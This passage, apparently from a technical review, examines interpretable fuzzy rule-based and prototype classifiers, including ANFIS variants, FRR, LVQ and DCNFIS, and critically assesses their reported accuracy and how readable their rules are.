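Researchers try to keep the fuzzy sets' labels meaningful by constraining the sets, and the rule list readable by limiting its size. The last column gives the values for the iris classifier, with sets labeled "medium" and "long".

| Constraint | What it requires | How to measure it | Iris example |
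|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every value fits some word | Degree of the best-fitting word, at the value where this is lowest | 0.5 |
| Distinguishability | Neighbouring words describe different values | Jaccard index: shared area divided by combined area | 0.14 |
| | | Possibility: the highest degree to which one value fits both words | 0.5 |
| | | Distance between the sets' centres and widths | 1.2 cm |
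| Order | "Medium" stays below "long" | Compare the centres | holds |
| Few rules | A person can read the whole list | Count them | 3 |
| Few conditions | A person can take in each rule | Count them | 2 |

The distance is $\sqrt{(c_1-c_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$. Recommended limits on size vary. Khaled and colleagues cite one group that suggests seven features, give or take two, another that allows at most three conditions per rule, and a third that warns against more than seven.

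Reducing the overlap between fuzzy sets makes them more distinguishable but weakens their coverage of the values between centres. In the desalination study, an expert-designed alternative to the clustered model uses evenly spaced Gaussian sets whose width is a quarter of the distance between centres. These sets hardly overlap, but a value halfway between two centres has a membership degree of only 0.135 in each set.

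The distance measure can also give a good score to sets that overlap heavily. On an input scaled from 0 to 1, the formula gives a distance of 0.5 for two Cauchy sets with centres 0.5 apart and widths of 1, yet the midpoint belongs to both sets to degree 0.94. All the measures of distinguishability compare the sets only with each other, so they don't show whether people would use the word "long" for the lengths the curve covers.

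### Too many features

If each feature has three words, a complete rule list has one rule for every combination of words, or $3^d$ rules for $d$ features. The four measurements in the iris data need 81 rules, and ten features need 59,049. Few tabular datasets have that many rows, so most of the rules for ten features would match few or no training examples.

Clustering avoids this growth, since the number of rules equals the number of clusters. But every rule then has a condition for every feature, and the firing strengths run into a second problem, which Cui, Wu and Xu (2021), in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, identified. Multiplying Gaussian degrees adds their exponents, so the strength of rule $j$ is $e^{Z_j}$, and its normalised strength is:

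$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{e^{Z_j}}{\sum_k e^{Z_k}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad Z_j = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(x_i-c_{ji})^2}{2\sigma_{ji}^2}$$

This is a softmax, a function that turns scores into shares, with the highest score's share growing very quickly as its lead increases. Each additional feature adds a term to every $Z_j$, so the gaps between rules tend to grow with the number of features. Suppose one rule fits an input better than another by an average of 0.05 per feature in the exponent. With 10 features, the gap is 0.5 and the weight is split 62 to 38 between the two rules. With 50 features the split is 92 to 8, and with 200 the better rule gets over 99.99 percent.

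Once the softmax has saturated, adding rules does not help much. On random data, Cui and colleagues found that any one input could activate only a limited number of rules, and that this limit fell as the number of features rose. On a set of book reviews with 400 features, most of the 60 rules contributed very little on average, both before and after training. Saturation also made the training steps more erratic.

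One rule decides each output of a saturated network, which may make the network look easy to explain, but that rule can match the input very poorly. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the three rules have exponents of −10, −50 and −30. The first rule has a firing strength of only 0.00005 but receives practically all the weight.

They compared several remedies on 14 datasets with 10 to 4,955 features, always using 30 rules. The standard network averaged 84.7 percent accuracy. Compressing the features into fewer combinations beforehand lowered the average to 82.2 percent. Starting instead with sets five times as wide raised it to 86.8 percent, but the best width depended on the number of features. Two changes to the normalisation worked more consistently. LogTSK, an earlier method by another team, replaces each firing strength $s$ with $-1/\log s$ and reached 87.5 percent. HTSK, their own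 method, divides each exponent by the number of features and reached 87.8 percent. Under HTSK, the two rules in the example above share the weight 51 to 49, however many features there are.

HTSK raised accuracy from 87.9 to 88.3 percent on a vowel dataset with 10 features, and from 95.6 to 98.2 percent on handwritten digits with 784 features. The largest gain was ten points on a cancer dataset with 2,000 features, but the test set had only 19 samples, so this amounts to about two more samples classified correctly.

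These remedies restore accuracy but make the rules harder to read. Dividing the exponent by $d$ is equivalent to making every fuzzy set $\sqrt{d}$ times as wide, or 20 times as wide for 400 features. If the sets are instead read as keeping their widths, "and" means the geometric mean of the membership degrees, so a rule can fire fairly strongly even when several conditions fail. In addition, nearly all the rules fire for every input. On the dataset with 4,955 features, the 30 rules contain 148,650 conditions.

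### Keeping the words while learning

One way to combine accuracy and meaning is to add a penalty for overlapping sets to the training error. The designer then has to choose the weight of the penalty, and a weighted sum can miss some of the best compromises altogether. Khaled and colleagues propose X-ANFIS, which keeps the two aims apart. After an initial clustering, each training pass has three steps:

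1. Least squares sets the conclusions.
2. Gradient descent adjusts centres and widths to reduce the prediction error.
3. A second gradient step moves the centres so that neighbouring sets approach a target distance, here about 0.5. It leaves the widths alone, because shrinking them could open gaps.

X-ANFIS was compared with ordinary ANFIS and the penalty method on nine regression datasets, with five rules in every model. Ordinary ANFIS had an average R² of 0.77 and distances between 0.08 and 0.16. X-ANFIS averaged 0.75 and reached a distance of 0.50 on all nine datasets. Its largest loss was on aerofoil noise, where R² fell from 0.56 to 0.43. The penalty method did much worse. On the power plant data, none of its 500 weightings achieved a distance above 0.25 without R² dropping below 0.8, while X-ANFIS had an R² of 0.92.

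The loss of accuracy is impressively small, but it's less clear that the fuzzy sets still match their verbal labels. Each model has five sets per feature, and the paper describes centres that stay between 0 and 1, so neighbouring centres can be at most 0.25 apart on average. A mean distance of 0.50 must therefore come partly from differences in width. A narrow set inside a wide one would count as distinguishable, although "medium" and "high" would not describe the pair. The comparison also changes two things at once, since ordinary ANFIS had Gaussian sets and X-ANFIS had Cauchy sets. Khaled and colleagues did not study the length of the rules. They conclude that the dataset with 81 features posed no problem for interpretability, but each of its five rules would have 81 conditions.

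A simpler approach is to fix the words and learn only the rules. In *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) do this with a classifier called FRR. Each feature has three trapezoid-shaped sets, "low", "medium" and "high", with corners at fixed percentiles of the data. Gradient descent could adjust the corners too, but they point out that low values might then not fit "low" best. FRR learns weights that choose the feature and word for each condition in a rule, or leave that condition out. The user sets the maximum number of rules and conditions in advance.

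FRR learned six rules for a diabetes dataset. One predicts diabetes if the glucose level is high, and the other five predict no diabetes. One of those five applies if blood pressure is high and insulin is low. A doctor might well question that rule, and can do so because it is short and training did not change what "high" and "low" mean.

The fuzzy tree learner from December 2025 also starts with fixed words, but builds its rules greedily. At each step it tries adding every available condition, such as "age is high", and keeps the one that most reduces the mixture of classes among the matching examples. Its measure is a fuzzy version of Gini impurity:

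$$\text{Gini}(R) = 1 - \sum_{c} p_c^2$$

The learner computes $p_c$, the share of class $c$, by adding up the degrees to which examples of that class match rule $R$ and dividing by the total for all examples. If virginicas account for three quarters of the total degree and versicolors for the rest, the impurity is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. The learner stops when no condition brings enough improvement.

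An optional step first adjusts the words so that, as far as possible, each one covers examples of a single class. It stores the corners of the three trapezoids as a series of positive steps from one corner to the next, ordered so that "medium" begins before "low" ends and reaches full height only after "low" ends. The words therefore stay in order and leave no gap, whatever the step sizes. Their meanings can still differ greatly from normal usage, since "low" might cover most of the range.

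### Accuracy on tabular data

Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues tested FRR on 40 common classification datasets of 80 to 19,020 examples each. They compared it with a fuzzy classifier whose rules came from a genetic algorithm, two decision trees (CART and C4.5), a rule network called RRL, and several models that people cannot easily read.

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
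| Genetic fuzzy classifier | 70.5 | 7 | 2.2 |
| C4.5 tree | 76.9 | 132 | 8.1 |
| FRR, single winner | 76.9 | 14 | 1.9 |
| FRR, additive voting | 78.0 | 32 | 1.3 |
| CART tree | 80.7 | 40 | 5.8 |
| Linear model | 82.2 | – | – |
| RRL rule network | 82.3 | 100 | 8.4 |
| Neural network | 82.8 | – | – |
| Support vector machine | 83.5 | – | – |
| Gradient boosting | 83.9 | – | – |
| Random forest | 85.9 | – | – |

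The abstract claims that FRR performs better than other explainable classifiers, but CART, the linear model and RRL were all more accurate. FRR's advantage is its small size, matching C4.5's accuracy with about a tenth of the rules. It trails a random forest, which combines many decision trees, by eight or nine points. Rudin's view that readable models usually do about as well as complex ones on meaningful measurements fits the linear model here better than it fits fuzzy rules.

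The tree learner's results are similar. On ten datasets it averaged 76.9 percent, or 79.7 with adjusted words, against 81.1 for FRR, 81.8 for CART and 83.6 for C4.5. The comparison included no black-box model. The tree learner scored highest on a credit dataset, at 86.1 percent, but got only 68.5 on skin diseases, where CART and C4.5 both got 86.9. It used about 10 rules on average. The paper reports averages of 40 for CART and 132 for C4.5, but these are the same as in the 40-dataset study, so they may not describe these ten datasets. The tree learner's clearest advantage is speed. With 10,000 examples, it trained in under 100 seconds, while the genetic method took over 10,000 seconds.

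Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues think the coarse words limited the accuracy of all the fuzzy classifiers, but the evidence is mixed. Adjusting the words raised the tree learner's average accuracy by 2.75 points, but nearly all of that came from one synthetic dataset, Ring, where accuracy rose from 59.9 to 83.7 percent. The average gain on the other nine datasets was 0.4 points. FRR scored 84.4 percent on Ring with the original words, so the greedy search also contributed to the tree learner's low accuracy there.

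### Hüllermeier's objection

Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, argues that fuzzy rules suit their original purpose of recording what an expert knows much better than they suit learning from data. His example of the original use is a textile expert's description of polyester dyeing, which has three inputs and eight rules, such as "if temperature is high and concentration is high, then colour yield is very high". The expert produced that model and understands it. When an algorithm learns the rules, the person has to read rules whose wording they did not choose.

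Hüllermeier argues that a flat list needs a very large number of rules to describe a relationship between many variables, because each rule covers only a small box in the space of inputs. He expects the number to grow exponentially, or nearly so, whether the rules come from a grid or from clusters. Deep networks handle complexity by building results in stages. Fuzzy systems can do this too. For instance, with three words per variable, splitting a function of three inputs into $g(x, h(y,z))$ reduces the number of rules from 27 to 18. But hierarchical systems are hard to design, and the intermediate quantity $h(y,z)$ may have no obvious meaning.

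The newer results contradict the strongest version of this claim. FRR and the tree learner use 10 to 32 rules on average, on datasets with up to 85 features, and they outperform the evolutionary algorithms that Hüllermeier regarded as the only way to fit such models. But their short rule lists are several points less accurate than other methods, and RRL recovers most of that loss only by using 100 long rules.

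How much a short list loses depends on the task. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained a related kind of network, whose units compute AND and OR, to recognise winning positions in noughts and crosses. The network found exactly the eight winning lines. RRL was also perfect, but used 314 rules on average. On census data about income, the AND/OR network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal classes) of 65 with 69 rules. The gradient-boosting program XGBoost scored 70, and RRL scored 80 with 2,855 rules. On a third task, predicting which way a balance tips, the AND/OR network scored below 58. A person can state the method in one sentence (multiply weight by distance on each side and compare), but an exact rule list would have to spell out all 625 cases. This strongly supports Hüllermeier's point that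 rules express some dependencies very badly.

He also calls the interpretability of learned fuzzy models a myth. The sets follow a random sample, including its outliers, and training tunes them for accuracy, so there may be no suitable word for them, let alone one that all users would understand the same way. He concludes that such models are no more interpretable than other types, and often less. He is right about unconstrained training, as the overlapping sets in ANFIS and the clustered desalination model show, but his conclusion is too strong for a list of 14 short rules with fixed words. However, the studies of FRR, X-ANFIS and the tree learner measure interpretability only by counting rules or comparing curves, and users were not asked in any of them what they took "high" to mean.

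Hüllermeier thinks that when data are scarce, the most useful approach is a mixed one, in which an expert fixes part of the model and data determine the rest. The desalination study comes closest to this. Khaled and colleagues used knowledge of membranes to reduce the measurements to three inputs and fixed three words for each. They pruned the 27 possible rules to 15 and used the data only to fit the rules' conclusions. The average error was 7.0 percent, against 8.2 percent for the clustered model. However, the absolute errors were almost identical (0.486 and 0.49), and each figure was the best of 100 attempts, so it is safer to treat the two models as tied. Even so, fixing the words did not reduce accuracy here.

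The conclusions of those 15 rules are much harder to interpret than the conditions, because each is a formula with four learned numbers. When Khaled and colleagues changed only the penalty on large numbers, the constant in the rule for medium values of all three inputs went from −14.88 to −0.48. An operator can tell when that rule applies but has little reason to think its formula describes how membranes behave.

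## Fuzzy rules as prototypes, and both on top of deep networks

A fuzzy rule whose sets are bell curves can also be read as a prototype, without describing the sets in words. The centres of the curves describe a typical case, such as a flower with particular petal measurements, and the rule's firing strength measures how similar a new input is to that case. This reading matters most for images and text, because the features that a backbone network produces have no verbal labels.

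### Learning vector quantisation

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a few labelled points and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Suppose it stores the centres of the three rules in the iris example, which are a versicolor with petals of 4.3 by 1.3 cm and two virginicas with petals of 5.5 by 2.0 cm and 5.5 by 1.3 cm. Their squared distances from the petal of 4.8 by 1.6 cm are 0.34, 0.65 and 0.58, so the classifier labels it versicolor. The closest prototype explains this label just as the winning rule explains a single-winner decision.

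Learning vector quantisation (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen developed in the 1980s, learns where to put the prototypes. In its first version, each training example attracts the nearest prototype if the two have the same label, and repels it otherwise. A later version moves two prototypes at once when the example $x$ lies near the boundary between them. It pulls $w^+$, the nearest prototype with the right label, closer and pushes $w^-$, the nearest with a wrong label, away:

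$$w^+ \leftarrow w^+ + \eta\,(x - w^+) \qquad\qquad w^- \leftarrow w^- - \eta\,(x - w^-)$$

Suppose the petal came from a virginica and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. The versicolor prototype moves from (4.3, 1.3) to (4.25, 1.27), and the nearer virginica prototype moves from (5.5, 1.3) to (5.43, 1.33). Their squared distances from the petal are now 0.41 and 0.47, so the classifier still gets this flower wrong. After a second step the distances are 0.50 and 0.38, and the answer changes to virginica.

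Repeated pushes can drive a prototype far away from the data, and these updates have no overall cost to keep them in check. In the mid-1990s Atsushi Sato and Keiji Yamada proposed a generalised version that has one:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

Here $d^+$ and $d^-$ are the squared distances from $x$ to $w^+$ and $w^-$. The cost lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classifier is right. For the petal it starts at 0.24/0.92 = 0.26 and falls to −0.13 after the two steps above. Training uses gradient descent to lower the total over all examples, usually after passing each cost through an S-shaped function. The cost changes with the two distances at these rates:

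$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial d^+} = \frac{2d^-}{(d^+ + d^-)^2} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial d^-} = \frac{-2d^+}{(d^+ + d^-)^2}$$

The signs show that training still pulls the right prototype closer and pushes the wrong one away. But the second rate shrinks towards zero as $d^-$ grows, so the push fades once the wrong prototype is far enough away.

An LVQ prototype is a point in feature space, so after training, the virginica prototype may have measurements that no flower in the data has. A reader can notice this with irises because the coordinates are in centimetres.

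### A Gaussian rule is a similarity

Multiplying Gaussian degrees adds their exponents, as in the formula for networks with many features. If "and" means multiplication, the firing strength of a Gaussian rule is therefore

$$s(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-c_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The sum on the right is the squared distance from the input to the prototype $c = (c_1, c_2, \dots)$, with each feature measured in units of its own $\sigma_i$. The strength is 1 at the prototype and falls with distance.

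With $\sigma$ = 0.51 cm for petal length, as before, and 0.30 cm for width, the scaled squared distances from the petal to the three prototypes are 1.96, 3.66 and 2.88, and the firing strengths are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.24. "If the petal is medium in length and medium in width" and "if the flower resembles one with petals of 4.3 by 1.3 cm" are computed in the same way. If the rules have equal weights, the single-winner scheme picks the smallest scaled distance, so it is a nearest-prototype classifier. Additive voting adds the firing strengths within each class, and virginica wins by 0.40 to 0.38.

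A picture of the prototype flower does not show $\sigma$, which determines whether half a centimetre counts as close. Nor can a single flower represent a rule that ignores a feature, such as "if the petal is long", which corresponds to an infinite $\sigma$ for width. FRR learns short rules that use only one or two conditions out of dozens of possible features, so a picture of a typical case adds little to them.

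### When fuzzy systems and radial basis function networks are the same

A radial basis function (RBF) network is a neural network whose hidden units each respond most strongly at one point, the unit's centre, and more weakly further away. In 1993 Jang, who also introduced ANFIS, and Sun proved that such a network and a fuzzy system compute the same function under five conditions:

1. The network has as many units as the fuzzy system has rules.
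2. The conclusion of every rule is a constant.
3. The sets within each rule are Gaussian and have the same variance, $\sigma^2$.
4. "And" means multiplication.
5. Both models combine their units in the same way, either by a weighted sum or by a weighted average.

Rules that end in formulas violate the second condition, triangular sets violate the third, and taking the minimum violates the fourth. The iris rules with $\sigma$ = 0.51 and 0.30 also violate the third condition, but dividing each measurement by its own $\sigma$ beforehand would fix that.

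Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, argue that a sixth condition is missing, that no two rules share a fuzzy set. Their example has two inputs with two fuzzy sets each, and four rules that cover the combinations. The equivalent RBF network has four centres at the corners of a rectangle. Training moves each centre separately, so they no longer form a rectangle. Converting the trained network back to a fuzzy system then takes eight fuzzy sets instead of the original four, so if one of the original sets stood for "hot", the new system has two definitions of "hot" for the same input.

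The iris rules have this problem because two of them use the word "long". Both virginica prototypes start at 5.5 cm. If training moves one to 5.3 cm and the other to 5.8 cm, "long" means something different in each rule.

Rules in fuzzy systems normally share fuzzy sets, so the sixth condition would exclude most of these systems. Andersen and colleagues therefore propose different restrictions. Each RBF unit has a separate variance for every input, the centres must stay on a grid, and units on the same grid line must share their variance for that input. Training may move a whole grid line, which changes the meaning of the corresponding word in every rule that uses it.

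In a reply printed with their letter, Jang writes that the original proof concerned only the calculation from input to output, not training. He is right, because for any fixed numbers, two rules can share a fuzzy set and the outputs will still be identical. The objection matters more for explanation, however, because training prototypes freely usually destroys the shared vocabulary that made the rule list readable. Jang suggests giving every rule its own sets, which preserves the equivalence but gives up the shared words from the start.

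### Prototypes that need a decoder

Pixel-by-pixel distance between images is a poor measure of how similar their contents are. For example, moving a handwritten 6 a few pixels to the left changes hundreds of pixel values. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) therefore places the prototypes in latent space and trains the backbone along with them.

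The network first encodes an image as a short list of numbers, $z$. For handwritten digits, it compresses 784 pixels to 40 numbers. It then computes the squared distance from $z$ to each of 15 prototypes, and each digit's score is a weighted sum of those distances. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If each class has one prototype, the weight between each prototype and its own class is −1, and all other weights are zero, the network is exactly a nearest-prototype classifier.

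A prototype here is a list of 40 numbers, which nobody can look at. The network therefore has a second half, a decoder, that learns to turn the numbers back into an image. Training minimises four terms at once: the classification error, the decoder's reconstruction error, and two that concern the prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and the encoded training images $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \min_i \|p_j - z_i\|^2 \qquad\qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_j \|z_i - p_j\|^2$$

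$R_1$ is small when every prototype is close to some training image, and $R_2$ is small when every training image is close to some prototype. Li and colleagues tested both terms on the task of recognising the viewing angle in computer-generated pictures of cars. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes did not look like cars. Without $R_2$, some prototypes looked alike, and the full set did not cover the data.

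The prototype layer barely reduced accuracy. On digits the network scored 99.22 percent, and two similar networks without the layer scored 99.23 and 99.24. On the cars it scored 93.5 percent, compared with 94.2 percent without the layer, a difference of one image in a test set of 154.

The explanation is harder to read than "it looks like this 6". The weights multiply distances, so a prototype mainly lowers the scores of classes whose prototypes are far from the image. One prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 for class 8 but 7.77 for class 1, so an image gains support for "1" by being unlike that 8. Another prototype looks like a 2 but has weights of −2.69 for class 2, −4.14 for class 8 and −4.82 for class 7, so anyone who judged it by the picture would connect it with the wrong digit. Li and colleagues discuss this case and print the whole table of weights, which, with 15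 prototypes and ten classes, is still short enough to check.

The decoder is a second weak point. It trains with the rest of the network, but deleting it after training would not change any prediction. All eleven decoded cars have the same average colour, and Li and colleagues infer that the network has learned that colour is irrelevant to the angle. That is plausible, but the decoder would also tend to produce an average colour if the latent numbers recorded colour and the prototype lay between cars of different colours.

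### Rules that compare an image with a photograph

Angelov and Soares (2019), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, display training photographs instead of using a decoder. Their classifier is explicitly both fuzzy and prototype-based. Each rule has the form "if the image resembles this prototype, the class is night scene", and the degree of resemblance serves as a membership degree. As its backbone, xDNN uses an existing network that describes an image by 4,096 numbers, without changing it.

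The method then goes through the training images of each class one at a time:

1. Compute the image's density, which is high when its features are close to the class average.
2. If the density is at least as high as that of every existing prototype, or at least as low, make the image a new prototype.
3. Otherwise, assign the image to the nearest prototype and shift that prototype's features towards it.

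To classify a new image, xDNN computes the image's similarity to every prototype with a Cauchy function, the slowly falling curve that X-ANFIS also uses. It then assigns the class of the most similar prototype, so one matching rule explains the answer, as in any single-winner scheme.

Angelov and Soares tested xDNN on 4,656 frames recorded from moving vehicles, in seven conditions such as "rainy night" and "tunnel". It reached 99.59 percent accuracy after about four seconds of training, while a conventional deep network reached 99.51 percent after 836 seconds. The accuracy gap is less than one image in a test set of about 930, so the shorter training time is the more meaningful result. The task may also favour methods that compare images with stored examples, since a random split can put nearly identical neighbouring frames from one drive in both the training and test sets.

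In the third step, xDNN replaces a prototype's features with a running average over all the images assigned to it, so the numbers it compares don't come from a single training image, although the paper describes prototypes as actual training images. xDNN sets the displayed photograph when it creates the prototype and never changes it. After 50 images, that photograph accounts for a fiftieth of the average. "The image resembles this photograph" then only approximately describes the comparison, and the display doesn't show how far the average has moved from the photograph's features. Showing the training image closest to the final average would reduce the error, and keeping the original features would remove it.

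For readability, xDNN also merges neighbouring prototypes of the same class into larger regions. The road-scene model has 27 of them. A rule that refers to a region is shorter, but it no longer identifies the photograph that the new image matched.

### DCNFIS: a fuzzy classifier as the last layer

*DCNFIS* (Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the structure of ANFIS. It replaces the final layers of an ordinary image network with a fuzzy classifier that has one rule per class, and trains the backbone and the rules together by gradient descent.

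ANFIS multiplies membership degrees, and with many features the product becomes too small for stable training. DCNFIS works with logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. The score of class $k$ is

$$\zeta_k = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \beta_{jk}\,(x_j-\mu_{jk})^2 + \sum_j W_{jk}\,x_j + b_k$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The first sum is the logarithm of a Gaussian rule's firing strength, with $\mu_{jk}$ as the centre of the set for feature $j$ and $\beta_{jk}$ as the inverse of its variance. The rest corresponds to the formula in a TSK conclusion.

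Ordinary ANFIS multiplies the firing strength by the formula's value, whereas DCNFIS adds the logarithm of the strength to that value. This can change the order of the classes. Yeganejou and colleagues expect the order to stay the same because the logarithm is an increasing function, but they take the logarithm of only one of the two factors. For example, if one class has a strength of 0.1 and a formula value of 5, and another has 0.9 and 1, the second class ranks higher by the products (0.5 and 0.9) but lower by the DCNFIS scores (2.70 and 0.89).

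The added formula also moves the prototype. If $\beta_{jk}$ is positive, completing the square shows that the score is highest at $\mu_{jk} + W_{jk}/\beta_{jk}$ rather than at the centre $\mu_{jk}$ of the fuzzy set. For a feature with $\mu$ = 1, $\beta$ = 2 and $W$ = 1, the condition fits best at 1 but the class score peaks at 1.5. An input can therefore match one rule best and still receive the label of another.

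Replacing the final layers costs very little accuracy on small images:

| Dataset | Backbone | Plain network (%) | DCNFIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | ResNet | 99.57 | 99.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | ResNet | 94.64 | 94.40 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | ResNet | 93.13 | 93.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 96.62 | 96.68 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | Wide ResNet | 78.50 | 77.53 |
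| ImageNet (1,000 kinds), new final layers only | Xception | 75.99 | 77.62 |
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Xception | 67.92 | 75.18 |

The figures above the ImageNet rows are averages of ten runs. Yeganejou and colleagues report two statistically significant differences, CIFAR-10 with ResNet and CIFAR-100 with Wide ResNet, both in favour of the plain network. Judging by their means and standard deviations, the loss on Fashion-MNIST should be significant too. These losses are small, at most one percentage point.

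The gains on ImageNet need more caution. Xception normally uses dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep the network from memorising its examples. No version of dropout existed for the fuzzy classifier, so Yeganejou and colleagues left it out of both models. Xception's training accuracy was above 99 percent when its test accuracy stalled near 68 percent, a typical sign of memorising. The comparison shows that DCNFIS does better than Xception when neither uses dropout, but not that it beats Xception trained normally. Yeganejou and colleagues acknowledge that their Xception scores are lower than the published ones.

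### No word for feature 217

An operator who reads "exhaust pressure is low" knows what to measure. A DCNFIS rule has conditions such as "feature 217 is near 1.8", with one for every feature the backbone produces. On ImageNet, the fuzzy classifier has about 4 million parameters, or about 4,000 for each of its 1,000 rules. Calling a value of 1.8 "medium" would not help, because the operator still would not know what feature 217 represents. Reading the rule as a prototype has the same problem, since a point in latent space is a list of such values.

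The meaning must therefore come from somewhere else, and three papers from 2026 supply it in different ways. Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis (2026), in *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime*, fit a second, readable model to the predictions of the first. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues use rules about sentiment to describe where a language-and-image model places patients' comments and film reviews. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, write rules about similarity to small pieces of training images. In each design, only part of what the reader sees belongs to the computation that produced the answer:

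| Work | Computes the answer | Post-hoc account or display |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Weighted distances to prototypes | Decoded pictures of the prototypes |
| Angelov and Soares | Highest similarity to averaged features | The photograph shown for each average |
| Yeganejou and colleagues | One rule per class over backbone features | Representative images and their saliency maps |
| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | Fuzzy rules over latent features | Saliency scores and a local fuzzy tree |
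| Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues | The embedding of each text | Clusters, and rules that predict them from sentiment |
| Vasilakakis and Iakovidis | Similarities to patch prototypes, averaged by class | Shortened rules and the patches shown with them |

### Saliency maps of representative images

Yeganejou and colleagues explain each DCNFIS rule with an image. They assign every training image to the rule that fits it best and choose the medoid of each group, which is the image with the smallest total distance to the others. They compute a saliency map of the medoid by guided backpropagation, a method that traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative influences along the way. DCNFIS uses neither the medoid nor the map to make predictions.

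To check the maps, they selected 18 of the 1,146 training images of clothes that one network misclassified. Each image's map looked more like the map for the predicted class than the one for the correct class. This is weak evidence, because they picked the examples themselves and judged the similarity by eye.

In Yeganejou and colleagues' own data, the class "T-shirt/top" covers both T-shirts and sleeveless tops, but its medoid is a short-sleeved T-shirt. DCNFIS correctly classified 31 of the first 32 sleeveless tops in the class, although they do not closely resemble the medoid. "It looks like this T-shirt" is therefore a poor explanation of those 31 decisions. Yeganejou and colleagues suggest splitting such classes into several groups, each with its own medoid.

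The maps nevertheless exposed a fault in the image preparation. An early version of the network was less accurate than the plain one, and its maps for sandals, trainers and ankle boots showed the faint outline of a top. A routine step had subtracted the average training image from every picture, and that average looks like a top because half the classes are tops or dresses. Omitting this step raised test accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

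### A second model fitted to the first

The maritime system uses simulated sensor readings from a naval frigate to predict whether the ship's engine needs maintenance. A deep network extracts features $u$, and each fuzzy rule fires to the degree $\exp(-\|Au+b\|)$, where the matrix $A$ stretches and rotates the latent space and $b$ sets the position of the centre. This degree again measures similarity to a prototype. But the rotation mixes the features, so a rule can no longer be read even as a set of separate conditions such as "feature 217 is near 1.8".

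Kalogeropoulos and colleagues use the sensor readings to explain the network's predictions. For each prediction, they collect similar cases, label them with the network's own predictions, and fit a small fuzzy decision tree to those labels. One resulting rule is "if exhaust pressure is low, the compressor is degraded". They report a confidence of 1 for this rule, meaning that the network predicted "degraded" for every case that matched it. This doesn't show whether the network used exhaust pressure to make those predictions.

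The words also have narrow meanings that depend on the case being explained. In the published examples, "low" exhaust pressure runs from 1.0475 to 1.0505 bar and "high" from 1.0495 to 1.0525. The tree sets these ranges from the neighbouring cases, so the same pressure could be low in one explanation and high in another. An engineer who remembered the rule without the numbers would be misled.

A separate saliency calculation ranks the sensors by how strongly a small change in each would affect the network's output. For the degraded compressor, it ranks air pressure first, with a score of 0.72. Neither of the tree's two rules for that case includes air pressure; they use exhaust pressure and compressor outlet temperature. The sensors probably rise and fall together, so either explanation could predict the network's output well, even though the two rely on different sensors.

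Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did test their explanations, on ten synthetic datasets in which only three features mattered. The saliency method recovered 96 percent of the right features with the fuzzy classifier and 88 percent without it, and the tree recovered over 90 percent. Those features were independent of one another, however, so the test leaves out the circumstance in which the two accounts disagreed. On the ship data the network's AUC was 0.99, the same as that of a support vector machine. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a healthy one.)

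### Rules about an embedding

In their work on stroke patients' comments, Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues used fuzzy rules to explain a representation rather than a classifier. They embedded 51 comments about rehabilitation exercises using CLIP, a network trained to place images and matching captions close together in a shared 512-dimensional latent space, and grouped the embeddings into four clusters. They also computed scores such as positivity and subjectivity from the words of each comment. A genetic algorithm then searched for fuzzy rules that predict a comment's cluster from those scores.

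The inputs of such a rule have clear names, but they come from a separate sentiment program, and CLIP does not use them. The rules are therefore a post-hoc description of how the embedding is arranged. Their accuracy, which measures how well they fit that arrangement, averaged 64 to 70 percent on the comments, depending on the settings. Two of the three rule lists in the paper have no rule for the fourth cluster, so they cannot identify it.

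The same method did much worse on 50,000 film reviews. A single rule list was right for only 36 percent of them, and restricting the task to 1,000 neighbouring reviews raised the average to between 44 and 47 percent. A gradient-boosting classifier, which does not have to be readable, reached 40 percent on the full set with the same sentiment scores. The low accuracy is therefore due more to the sentiment scores than to the rules, because sentiment explains little of how CLIP arranges film reviews.

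### Words for similarity

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis avoid naming the features by applying the words to similarities. They study images from inside the digestive tract. An existing vision transformer, which they do not retrain, divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers. Clustering the patches of each class gives between 5 and 15 prototypes per class. The similarity of patch $f$ to prototype $p_k$ is

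$$s_k = 1 - \frac{\|f-p_k\|}{\sum_j \|f-p_j\|}$$

which the method then rescales to run from 0 to 1. Three triangular sets turn each similarity into "low", "medium" or "high". A condition such as "similarity to abnormal prototype 6 is high" therefore has a word that means something and a picture to go with it.

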